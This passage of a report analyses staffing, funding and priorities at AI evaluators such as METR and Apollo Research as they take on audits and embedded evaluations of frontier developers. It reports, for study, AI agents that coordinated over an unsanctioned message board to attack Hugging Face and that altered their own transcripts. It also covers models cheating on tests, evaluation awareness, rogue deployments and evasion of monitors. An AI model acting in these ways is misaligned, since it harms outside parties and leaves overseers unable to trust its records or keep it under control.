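METR does not accept money from AI companies, or donations made by their employees or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*. The rule used to be less strict. In her earlier appeal, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. The new rule excludes some people who understand METR's work well and can afford to support it, but donors still promised it $71 million. Charging developers for audits would bring in more money, but METR would have to give up the policy.

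METR depends on free credits from the companies for evaluations, research and engineering. According to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a critical commentary on the cyberforensics post, METR used about $400,000 of credits donated by OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At $50,000 per person-month, the same sum would pay for eight months of one person's work.

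A small evaluator needs as many credits as a large one to run the same test. If a test has 200 tasks and evaluators run each one five times, they have to pay for 1,000 runs whether three people study the results or thirty. Hiring more people might increase the bill, because they would think of more tests to run. METR's tasks are also getting longer, and a model usually uses more computing power on a longer task.

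With $71 million, METR could itself pay to test models that are already on sale, although every $600,000 it spent this way would leave it with one fewer person-year of staff. But a developer has to agree to provide access to an unreleased model or a version without the usual safeguards. If an auditor ran out of credits halfway through testing such a model, it would have to request more from the company it was auditing.

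## Apollo Research: staff, money and change of priorities

Apollo Research is about the same size as METR, but its staff have more other work competing for their time. It charges developers for evaluations, has taken money from investors and sells software. In May 2026 it made evaluations of current models its second research priority, behind more basic research.

### Staff

Apollo Research listed 37 people some time after May 2026. The figure of about 20 staff that circulates online is out of date. It fits an older list, Apollo Research's *Team*, which named 22 people before January 2026.

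| Function | Before January 2026 | After May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 1 | 1 |
| Technical staff, including security | 13 | 27 |
| Governance | 4 | 4 |
| Operations | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 37 |

Almost all the growth was in technical staff, but only some of them evaluate models. The 27 include researchers, engineers who build the monitoring product, and people who look after infrastructure and security. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, a job advertisement from autumn 2025, named an evaluations team of 11, which is the best guide to the number of evaluators. Apollo set up its product team after that, so a good part of the later hiring was probably for the product.

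If the evaluations team still had 11 people, it would have 132 of the organization's 444 person-months a year. Audits could then take up 30% of Apollo's staff time only if the evaluators did nothing else. To exceed 30%, Apollo would have to move people from other teams.

Most of Apollo's staff work in London or San Francisco. The San Francisco office had three people in May 2026, and Apollo wanted more than ten there by the end of the year, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026). Staff in San Francisco are particularly useful for embedded evaluations because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. Apollo also planned to open a Washington office in June to help officials understand the risks of scheming and of models that companies use internally. Because that office would do policy work, it would add few people who can carry out an audit.

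### Grants and fundraising

Donations funded Apollo at first. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave it $1,535,480 in June 2023 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and later another $2,178,700 (*Apollo Research — General Support*). Apollo also received an AI Safety Fund grant to research monitors that detect scheming in AI agents. The 11 grant recipients shared more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

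By the end of 2024 Apollo also had income from contracts with governments and frontier developers, but it had only enough money for about nine months. It tried never to fall below six months' worth. In its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo appealed for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year over the long term. As in its first year, fundraising took up its leaders' time and its salaries were uncompetitive.

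Apollo had nevertheless hired five people in the previous six months, each its first choice for the post. At that point it seems to have been short of money more than talent, since it could find the people it wanted but could not count on being able to pay many more of them.

Apollo's current budget is uncertain. According to the wiki entry *Apollo Research*, the blog Astral Codex Ten guessed in November 2025 that Apollo spent $15 million a year and METR $5 million. The guess was probably too low for METR, which had already spent more than that in 2024, and may have been too high for Apollo. If Apollo had 22 staff, it would have been spending nearly $700,000 per person, which would be surprising for an organization that had complained about its salaries a year earlier. With 37 staff, the figure would be about $400,000 per person, which is more plausible.

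### Becoming a company

Until 2026 Apollo worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations for a project and handles its legal administration. In December 2024 it expected to leave the sponsor within a few months as a nonprofit. It left in January 2026 as a public benefit corporation instead.

Apollo Research (2026) gave a lack of capacity as its main reason for the change. It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it expected to struggle to meet it as a nonprofit. It gave no figures for the demand, such as how many evaluations it had turned down. But the explanation fits its earlier trouble with fundraising, since investors can provide a large sum at once if they expect the company to grow.

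The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round after the conversion, joined by nine other investors. They offered more than Apollo wanted to take. Apollo did not announce how much it raised, and there appears to be no public filing that would show the amount, such as the notice American companies send to the securities regulator after selling shares privately. METR's tax filings make its finances much easier to check.

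Apollo raised this money to build its product, so it does not directly fund more evaluators. Donors still cover part of the governance work and some of the research. For evaluations, Apollo asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

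Apollo can grow by charging developers for evaluations, an option METR has ruled out by refusing their money. If six companies each bought an audit, Apollo could use the fees to hire auditors. The same policy also bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from working on that developer's evaluation, so a recruit who still held OpenAI shares could not help audit OpenAI.

The conversion should also help with hiring. Unlike METR, Apollo now offers its staff shares, according to Apollo Research's *We're hiring*. Shares in a small company are risky, but they may appeal to people leaving a frontier developer. Apollo aims to have successful candidates start within three months of applying. Someone who applied on 3 December 2026, when the White House deadlines became public, would start by early March, two months after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.

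To protect its mission from commercial pressure, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January 2026, so it had one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had previously advised Apollo and runs the AI Futures Project. Mission directors would hold a third of the votes on a board of three or six. Unless they have powers beyond their votes, the other directors could outvote them on whether to move staff from evaluations to the product. Apollo said in January that it was still working on further safeguards.

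### Whether the product will pay for evaluators or absorb them

The product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write software. It compares each action an agent is about to take with what the user asked for, blocks risky actions and gives a reason. For example, it can stop an agent from changing a company's live systems without being asked. It also reviews past sessions for incidents such as an agent sending data to the wrong place. Customers can install it themselves with one command, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*.

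Watcher seems to have found users. It processes trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) a month for software teams at start-ups and multinational companies, according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, though heavy use is only weak evidence of profit.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues for such products in a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products*. He expects safety research to need far more computing power as AI automates parts of it, and thinks an organization might be able to spend $10 million to $100 million on this in 2026 or 2027. He argues that investors would probably provide that much money faster than donors, and that customers also supply evidence of how agents fail in real use, which researchers would otherwise struggle to get.

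Some of Apollo's product work would directly help an auditor. The White House accord calls for companies to monitor their models, and people who build monitors should be good at finding weaknesses in monitors built by others. Apollo has already tested the system Anthropic uses to decide whether its coding agent may take an action. An evaluations team could also use Apollo's monitors to search long records of model behavior for suspicious steps, which would save its researchers a lot of reading.

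But Watcher needs many of the same people as evaluations. Apollo Research's advertisement *Applied Researcher Monitoring* said that the new monitoring researchers would work closely with Hobbhahn and with software engineers from the evaluations team. Later, in 2026, Apollo advertised four product jobs at once, including an engineering manager and an engineer to work directly with customers. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* said that the main obstacle to the company's monitoring work was the need for "more hands on deck". More revenue would not solve that quickly.

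Hobbhahn's role seems to have moved in the same direction. In autumn 2025 he managed the evaluations team. The 2026 staff list has him under monitoring and product, with Alexander Meinke as head of research. This may simply be a sensible division of work in a larger organization, but the chief executive is now responsible for a product.

Hobbhahn acknowledged in his essay that if what customers want differs too much from what reduces extreme risks, a company gets "pulled sideways" and gives up safety progress for short-term profit. He thought the two were most likely to coincide in monitoring, but said that nobody had yet verified this in practice. One reader replied that successful start-ups usually change direction at least once, and can return to their original aim later with more money and a larger team. That could work for a research program, but a developer that needed an audit every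 year could not wait for Apollo to return.

Product sales could also limit which developers Apollo can audit. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Under that rule, Apollo could sell Watcher to a bank, but a large sale to Google might prevent it from working as an embedded evaluator at Google. This conflict could well arise, because Apollo said at its conversion that it would first look for customers among companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents.

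For the next year or so, Watcher will probably take up more skilled people than its revenue can pay for. The investors' money is for the product, and a young product usually needs more engineers before it makes a profit. Evaluations could still benefit later, particularly if shares make Apollo a more attractive employer. Outsiders could best judge the effect by the size of the evaluations team, which Apollo last made clear in 2025.

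### Evaluations as the second priority

In December 2024 Apollo planned to test more models before release. By May 2026 its main research question was whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, including whether training on longer tasks makes models more inclined to deceive. Evaluating current models had become its second priority because, Apollo argued, such evaluations cannot show what the next generation will do.

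Apollo planned to keep evaluating models and was still hiring people to run evaluation campaigns. It called these campaigns "central to the agenda" because researchers need to observe many models to tell a general pattern from a quirk of one system. But a researcher who wants to understand scheming can study only the most informative models, while an auditor has to examine whatever the developer has released, even if it is scientifically uninteresting.

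At the end of 2025, Apollo advertised for an engineer to run an evaluation campaign on major developers' models every couple of weeks, or roughly 26 a year. Far fewer campaigns lead to a published result. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 evaluations that contributed to system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, between August 2024 and July 2026. Six of these were in 2026, on five dates that were about five and a half weeks apart on average.

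Part of the gap probably comes from testing the same model more than once. Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. A campaign may also serve Apollo's own research or produce results that the developer keeps private. So a campaign every two weeks does not mean Apollo could deliver 26 audits a year, since audits also need interviews and records.

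Most of the published evaluations were also for one developer, with 12 of the 16 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Between 5 December 2025 and 9 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made 11 major releases by the count used earlier. Apollo's list includes all four from OpenAI, one of Anthropic's four and none of xAI's three. According to the Anthropic entry, for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo can evidently keep up with one developer that releases models often, but it has not published evaluations at that rate for several developers at once.

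Evaluations have also become harder to interpret. In September 2025, Apollo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognizes it is being tested. In May 2026, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had yet seen. Such models may behave better in tests than in real use, so evaluators have to build more realistic tests or study the models' reasoning, and both take more time.

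### The turn to embedded evaluation

Apollo changed its priorities again in the autumn of 2026, this time toward working inside developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, argued that testing a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It also argued that outsiders would need the same access as employees to find such problems in time. Apollo had spent the previous couple of months preparing to work in this way.

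The new role soon took the place of other work. Earlier in the year Apollo had promised more campaigns against several developers' monitoring systems. After a second pilot of this kind, with OpenAI in September, it decided to concentrate on embedded evaluations, which would let it assess a company's monitoring as a whole. This was at least the third large change in two years. In December 2024 Apollo had hoped to expand its interpretability team, which studied how models work internally, but its May 2026 update described no such team. A small research organization is right to change its priorities as it learns more, but a developer or regulator arranging annual audits would want a promise that the auditor will still be doing them in three years.

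Embedded work suits an auditor better than Apollo's earlier campaigns did, because evaluators can see training, safeguards and internal use as well as the finished model. It also occupies staff for longer, because they have to learn the developer's systems first, and the developer may not want them to join a rival's audit soon afterwards. Someone who tests models from outside can move from one developer to another within a month.

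Detecting scheming requires different skills from building models, so one outside team could develop those skills and use them at several companies, which might save money. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* includes this argument for outside assessments of how companies train their models, but adds that it works only if such assessments become normal practice. If only one developer cooperated, Apollo would bear the cost of building the expertise and could not use it elsewhere.

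Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too few resources. Apollo's own resources are already stretched. In November it announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six come from the technical staff, more than a fifth of Apollo's technical staff will be busy at OpenAI when the other developers have to choose their auditors.

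## METR's assessment of four companies and its OpenAI incident investigation

Two projects from 2026 show how much work METR has to do to examine a developer closely. METR spent months planning the Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had almost no time to plan its investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR was studying risk and behavior in both projects, not compliance with a safety framework, but a compliance auditor would need much of the same access and face similar negotiations to get it.

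### The stages of the Frontier Risk Report

In its November 2025 progress report, METR proposed assessing the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, then combining the results into a public assessment of the industry. The idea grew out of its evaluation of GPT-5, in which METR tried to judge the danger from both GPT-5 and the models that might soon follow it.

80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026) places the assessment in February and March 2026. If METR began work in that period, it took up to 15 weeks to publish, including seven after the end of March. This excludes the time it spent arranging the companies' participation.

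METR first had to persuade the companies to take part, because it has no power to compel them. It could build on existing relationships, since in the autumn of 2025 it had reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk and evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release. Persuading the same four companies again should be easier, since they now know what they are agreeing to. But METR planned to repeat the exercise only with willing companies, so a company that disliked its first assessment could leave, and METR would have to start from the beginning with any new one.

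METR then hired an outside law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to advise on how to structure the project and negotiate the contracts. These had to cover access to each company's models, the use of non-public information, a private report for each company and a public report on all four. Repeating the assessment would probably reduce the work at this stage the most, because METR can reuse most of the text. METR's headcount understates the effort involved because outside lawyers did part of the work.

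According to its progress report of June 2026, METR next asked the companies how they used and monitored AI agents internally, and how often the models' written reasoning had turned out to be misleading. It also obtained statements that the companies had not deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible, and some companies privately reported incidents. METR can reuse its questions in later assessments, but it needs new answers each time because part of an answer becomes obsolete when, for example, a company gives its agents new permissions.

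METR measured the agents' abilities on six benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), four of them its own, and gave the agents eight open-ended challenges. It separately tested whether models could solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which matters because companies monitor that reasoning for signs of trouble. METR researcher David Rein also spent three weeks at Anthropic testing its monitoring.

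Running the tests should get cheaper, because METR has built Hawk, a platform for running evaluations on a very large scale, and released it for others to use. Designing the tests will not get cheaper, because tasks become too easy as models improve. 80,000 Hours reported that the best models in the assessment completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. Checking the results may even get more expensive, because models sometimes try to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough.

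METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public evidence it could publish, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a page that collects METR's announcements. The public report was more than 300 pages long. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

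Approval is the stage least likely to get easier, because each company would have to review the new confidential information in a second report. The slowest of the four companies may determine when METR can publish. Adding a fifth would mean another private report and another set of lawyers, though the model tests would need little redesign.

The $5 million METR sought for risk assessment in 2026 gives a rough estimate of the total effort. At the $50,000 per person-month assumed earlier, it would pay for 100 person-months, or 12.5 per assessment if METR assessed four companies twice that year. The real figure could be lower, because METR also counts reviews of companies' own reports and some pre-release evaluations as risk assessment. It could also be higher, because $5 million is what METR asked for, not what it spent. At 12.5 person-months per assessment, a quarter of METR's technical staff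 could assess three companies twice a year.

### Why METR prefers periodic assessments

The Frontier Risk Report gave a more exact reason for examining the whole company than METR's earlier warnings about unreleased models had. It divided the danger into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get away with it). An evaluator can learn a good deal about means and motive by testing a model, but opportunity depends mostly on the company, which decides what its agents may access and who watches them. So the same model could be fairly safe at one company and dangerous at another.

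Apollo Research agrees that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. One of its examples is whether the company's monitors cover every place it uses the model. Testing a finished model for longer would not show whether they do.

A company-wide assessment can also draw on more kinds of evidence. METR used incidents from several models and companies, which an evaluator of one new model would rarely have. METR wrote that this breadth and the depth of its access let it put an upper limit on the current risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

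The main weakness of periodic assessment is the gap between reports. METR designed its method for a six-month cycle but warned in its first report that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible "in the coming months". By the count used earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made 12 major releases in the six months after 19 May. If one of those models had been much more dangerous than its predecessors, METR might not have examined it for months. A fixed schedule therefore needs an exception for large jumps in ability, and staff must be available to do the extra assessment.

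Periodic assessment probably doesn't save work either. The same three companies made 17 major releases in the year to 5 December 2026, and assessing each company twice in that time would take six assessments. METR would therefore save work only if a company-wide assessment took less than about three times as much work as evaluating one release. That seems unlikely, because a company-wide assessment involves private reports, requests for information and tests of internal monitoring. Periodic assessment does let a small organization know months ahead when it will need its people.

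So far METR has done the periodic work in addition to evaluating new models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Developers still want to publish something about a new model on launch day, and METR may find it hard to refuse them because it depends on them for all its other access.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test on tens of thousands of AI agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face. On 28 July METR published a proposal that companies log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones more deeply, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR agreed terms with OpenAI the next day, and its team started work at the company that evening.

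The team had three members. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR had led the Frontier Risk Report, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, on a contract with METR. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

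| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Message-board entries available | Limit on AI use, tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

The investigation needed repeat visits because the data were incomplete. OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and the full set of message-board entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit. On 3 August the team asked OpenAI to choose between supplying broader data and accepting a report that clearly stated what was missing. OpenAI chose the report, which was quicker. During the second visit, the team traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that had written them and found that most of those agents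 were missing from its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled a much fuller set and invited the team back.

The final transcripts contained a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. If OpenAI had supplied them at the start, the team could probably have skipped a visit and a lot of rewriting. But OpenAI was still investigating the incident, so it may not have known at the end of July what a complete set would include. An auditor who arrives soon after an incident will often have this problem.

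Three people working for six days comes to 18 person-days, a little less than one person-month. The team also wrote a lot between visits. It sent OpenAI six versions of the report, and OpenAI gave four rounds of feedback and redactions. If all three people had worked full time from 29 July until publication on 26 August, the total would have been just under three person-months. The true figure is probably between one and three person-months.

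OpenAI's employees also put in time. The team spoke to nine researchers in some depth, and other employees had to collect data and check each draft for trade secrets. OpenAI allowed the team only thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report had more than a hundred, so the team had to paraphrase some of the evidence.

OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits, which is almost $67,000 for each day on site and well over twice the assumed cost of three person-months. The credits paid for AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues thought a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

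Even so, staff time remained the limit. The AI agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the three investigators had to understand and check. The investigators had the agents search the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior, but for three of the final searches they did not have time to read and use much of the output. One agent also left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. At that point, a fourth investigator might have been more useful than another $100,000 of credits.

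The team found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also found that agents had altered parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, so the investigators had the extra work of checking whether their evidence was genuine.

### What the investigation left out

The team agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and whether the test had encouraged them. Six resembled questions in METR's July proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July.

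The investigation's scope excluded everything else, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The team also left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The team could not run new experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

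For auditing, the most important topics METR's investigation excluded were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. A compliance auditor would want to start with these, since a developer's promises concern its own conduct. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help it find improvements. The one to three person-months therefore covered only a narrow study of the agents' behavior, and a full audit of the incident would have taken considerably more.

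Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, objected to the limits, saying the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. The article called for a regulator that could compel AI companies to cooperate and hand over evidence. Such a regulator could widen the scope, but it would also need investigators. This team ran short of time on seven questions, so the same three people could hardly have answered fifteen in August.

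### Why unplanned work is hard on METR

The OpenAI investigation occupied two of METR's staff of about 35, Wijk and Cotra, for most of August. Few others at METR could have known the four companies and the assessment method as well as they did. In May, METR expected to begin its second round of company assessments within a few months, and a six-month cycle would have put that work in August and September. It is unclear whether the investigation delayed the second round.

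METR had other projects under way at the same time. Between late August and early November, it published its account of the two security incidents, its evaluation of Opus 5.5, its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, and the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring that it ran with another Redwood employee. Different people probably did much of this work, but they all came from the same small technical staff.

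The investigation also created work after it ended. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident and on how to anticipate others. METR's leaders could hardly have declined, but estimates of what an investigation will require usually leave out such tasks.

METR could prepare for the next incident by keeping investigators available. Two people on permanent standby would use 24 person-months a year, almost a quarter of the 105 available for audits in the earlier example. Letting them do research that they can drop at short notice would be more sensible. Developers would still not want the people on call assigned to their annual audits, because an incident could delay the work. Borrowing someone, as METR did from Redwood, helps only if the other organization isn't busy with the same incident.

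The number of incidents is also a concern. The Decoder noted that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens across the major AI companies. Most would not justify an investigation on this scale, but six a year at three person-months each would require 18 person-months and, at the same rate of computing, $2.4 million in credits. METR could do that many only if developers kept inviting it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

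METR's researchers may also prefer investigations to audits. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that the science is not yet advanced enough for evaluators to verify companies' safety claims. She thinks the claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that outsiders would do more good by producing new evidence and publishing enough of it for other scientists to judge. This work also takes time, and partly because of limited capacity, her team described its methods in an appendix but did not publish the prompts it gave its AI agents.

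Cotra's argument is strong for broad claims, such as that a model's risk is very low, but weaker for the specific controls in a safety framework. An auditor can already check whether staff reviewed a threat model every quarter, even if the science of AI risk is immature. But if other senior researchers at METR share her priorities, they will want to spend their time on investigations, and METR's audit share could stay low even after it hires more people.

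## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators stay for weeks or months. These embedded evaluations provide some of the best figures for how many people it takes to study one question closely from inside a developer, though none of them is a compliance audit.

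### From the September pledges to the pilots

The break-in drew public attention to the danger of losing control of AI. In September, leaders of frontier developers called for pacing development of the most advanced models, starting with embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged to give outsiders "employee-like access" to his company's systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies signed the White House accord at the end of the month.

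Apollo Research objects to relying on tests of finished models, partly because a model in internal use might already try to poison its successor. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to assess the whole training run, including intermediate checkpoints, tasks and rewards, records of what the model did, and the developer's response to warning signs.

Having evaluators work inside developers is a reasonable way to address the weaknesses of testing at release, but it gives the evaluators far more to examine. A training run that ends in one released model may also produce many checkpoints and a huge number of records.

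### METR at Anthropic

METR's main project at Anthropic began before either company made its pledge. From 12 August to 29 October, a team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. That comes to about 27.5 person-weeks, or 6.3 person-months.

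In that time the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also studied employee surveys, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks.

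METR also used this evidence to write its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. A separate team would have had to repeat many of the interviews, so combining the two projects probably saved a lot of time.

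On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. By then the study had only two weeks left. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

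Six people working full time would be almost a quarter of METR's technical staff. But the study of AI research took far less effort than six people working full time, so the number of people with access is a poor guide to the effort involved. Some may work at Anthropic for only part of the week or join for a single project.

Besides METR, Anthropic uses SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and it has held early discussions with several others. METR therefore does not have to cover every risk at Anthropic, but each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems.

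### Apollo Research at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a different subject. The arrangement with Apollo has the clearest figures. Six people are to work inside OpenAI for four months:

*6 people × 4 months = 24 person-months*

This assumes that all six work on the pilot full time. If they all came from the evaluations team, and that team still had 11 members, the pilot would use more than half of the team's time for four months. At the $50,000 per person-month assumed for METR, the staff time would cost $1.2 million.

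All of this effort is for one family of risks at one company. Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's models ever try to subvert their own alignment and control mechanisms, or those of their successors. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo argued that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely continue:

- training did not give the model an incentive for subversion;
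- strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, found no tendency toward it;
- the model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally;
- the company would detect any reasoning that led to subversion.

To check the claim about training, Apollo needs records of what the model did and which behavior earned a reward. To check the claim about internal use, it needs logs of the model's work and the alerts from the company's monitors. If Apollo divided its time equally, it would have six person-months for each claim, about as much as METR spent on its study of AI research at Anthropic.

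The pilot follows principles that Apollo Research published on 30 September. Under these principles, an evaluator tries to verify or falsify a developer's safety claim and reports the result publicly. Many of the principles come from auditing in other high-stakes industries, and Apollo calls them a minimal starting point. A defined claim helps a small team plan, because the team can decide in advance what evidence would settle the claim.

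Apollo warned about too few resources, poor access, and findings that have little influence on the developer's decisions. Hiring more evaluators would not solve the last two problems.

Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will publish one report on the incentives in training and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI is to supply the tools and compute for independent tests. If OpenAI keeps up its pace of the past year, it will make about two more major releases during the four months, so Apollo's second report may well describe models that are no longer OpenAI's newest.

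### Transluce, METR and Goodfire at OpenAI

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, is due to spend six weeks at OpenAI starting in early December. It will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can test a handful of models, read their raw written reasoning and review many transcripts of earlier runs.

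Transluce did not announce the size of its team. Each full-time member would provide about 1.4 person-months over the six weeks, so a team of four would provide between five and six. The period includes Christmas and New Year, which could considerably reduce the working time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

OpenAI plans to have METR do two assessments. The first would look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for success. METR would choose its own priorities within that run and could test checkpoints, read training records and examine the company's monitoring data. The second would retest OpenAI's monitors, which METR and Redwood Research had already tested in a three-week exercise.

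These projects match two of the three kinds of assessment in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR recommends studying a developer's internal incidents and training, testing whether its agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and measuring how much AI speeds up its research. The study at Anthropic was of the last kind. If each kind took about 6.3 person-months, all three would take about 19 for one developer, although work on incidents and training could easily take longer than a study with 15 interviews.

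The researchers Goodfire will embed at OpenAI study the internal workings of models. They will mainly help OpenAI monitor, debug and align its training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. It may make the models safer, but it adds little audit capacity, because an auditor has to reach a conclusion for people outside the company.

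The table compares the arrangements. A dash means that there is no firm figure to use.

| Evaluator and developer | People | Duration | Person-months | Question | Access | Who pays for compute | What the evaluator publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 with access; about 2.5 full-time equivalents on the study | 11 weeks for the study | About 6.3 | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic | A study and a review, with redactions |
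| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | 24 if all work full time | Do models try to subvert their developer, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, checkpoints and records; scope in dispute | OpenAI | Two reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | — | 6 weeks | About 1.4 per person | Do OpenAI's alignment tests detect bad behavior? | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI | One report, on released models only |
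| METR at OpenAI, alignment | — | — | — | Did the largest reinforcement learning run produce misaligned behavior? | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring data from one run | OpenAI | — |
| METR at OpenAI, monitoring | — | — | — | Can agents get past OpenAI's monitors? | Preliminary agreement only | OpenAI | — |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | — | What is happening inside models during training? | Model internals | — | Lessons as the work progresses |

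Transluce, like METR, takes no payment for this work, so its donors pay for the staff.

### How limits on access use up staff time

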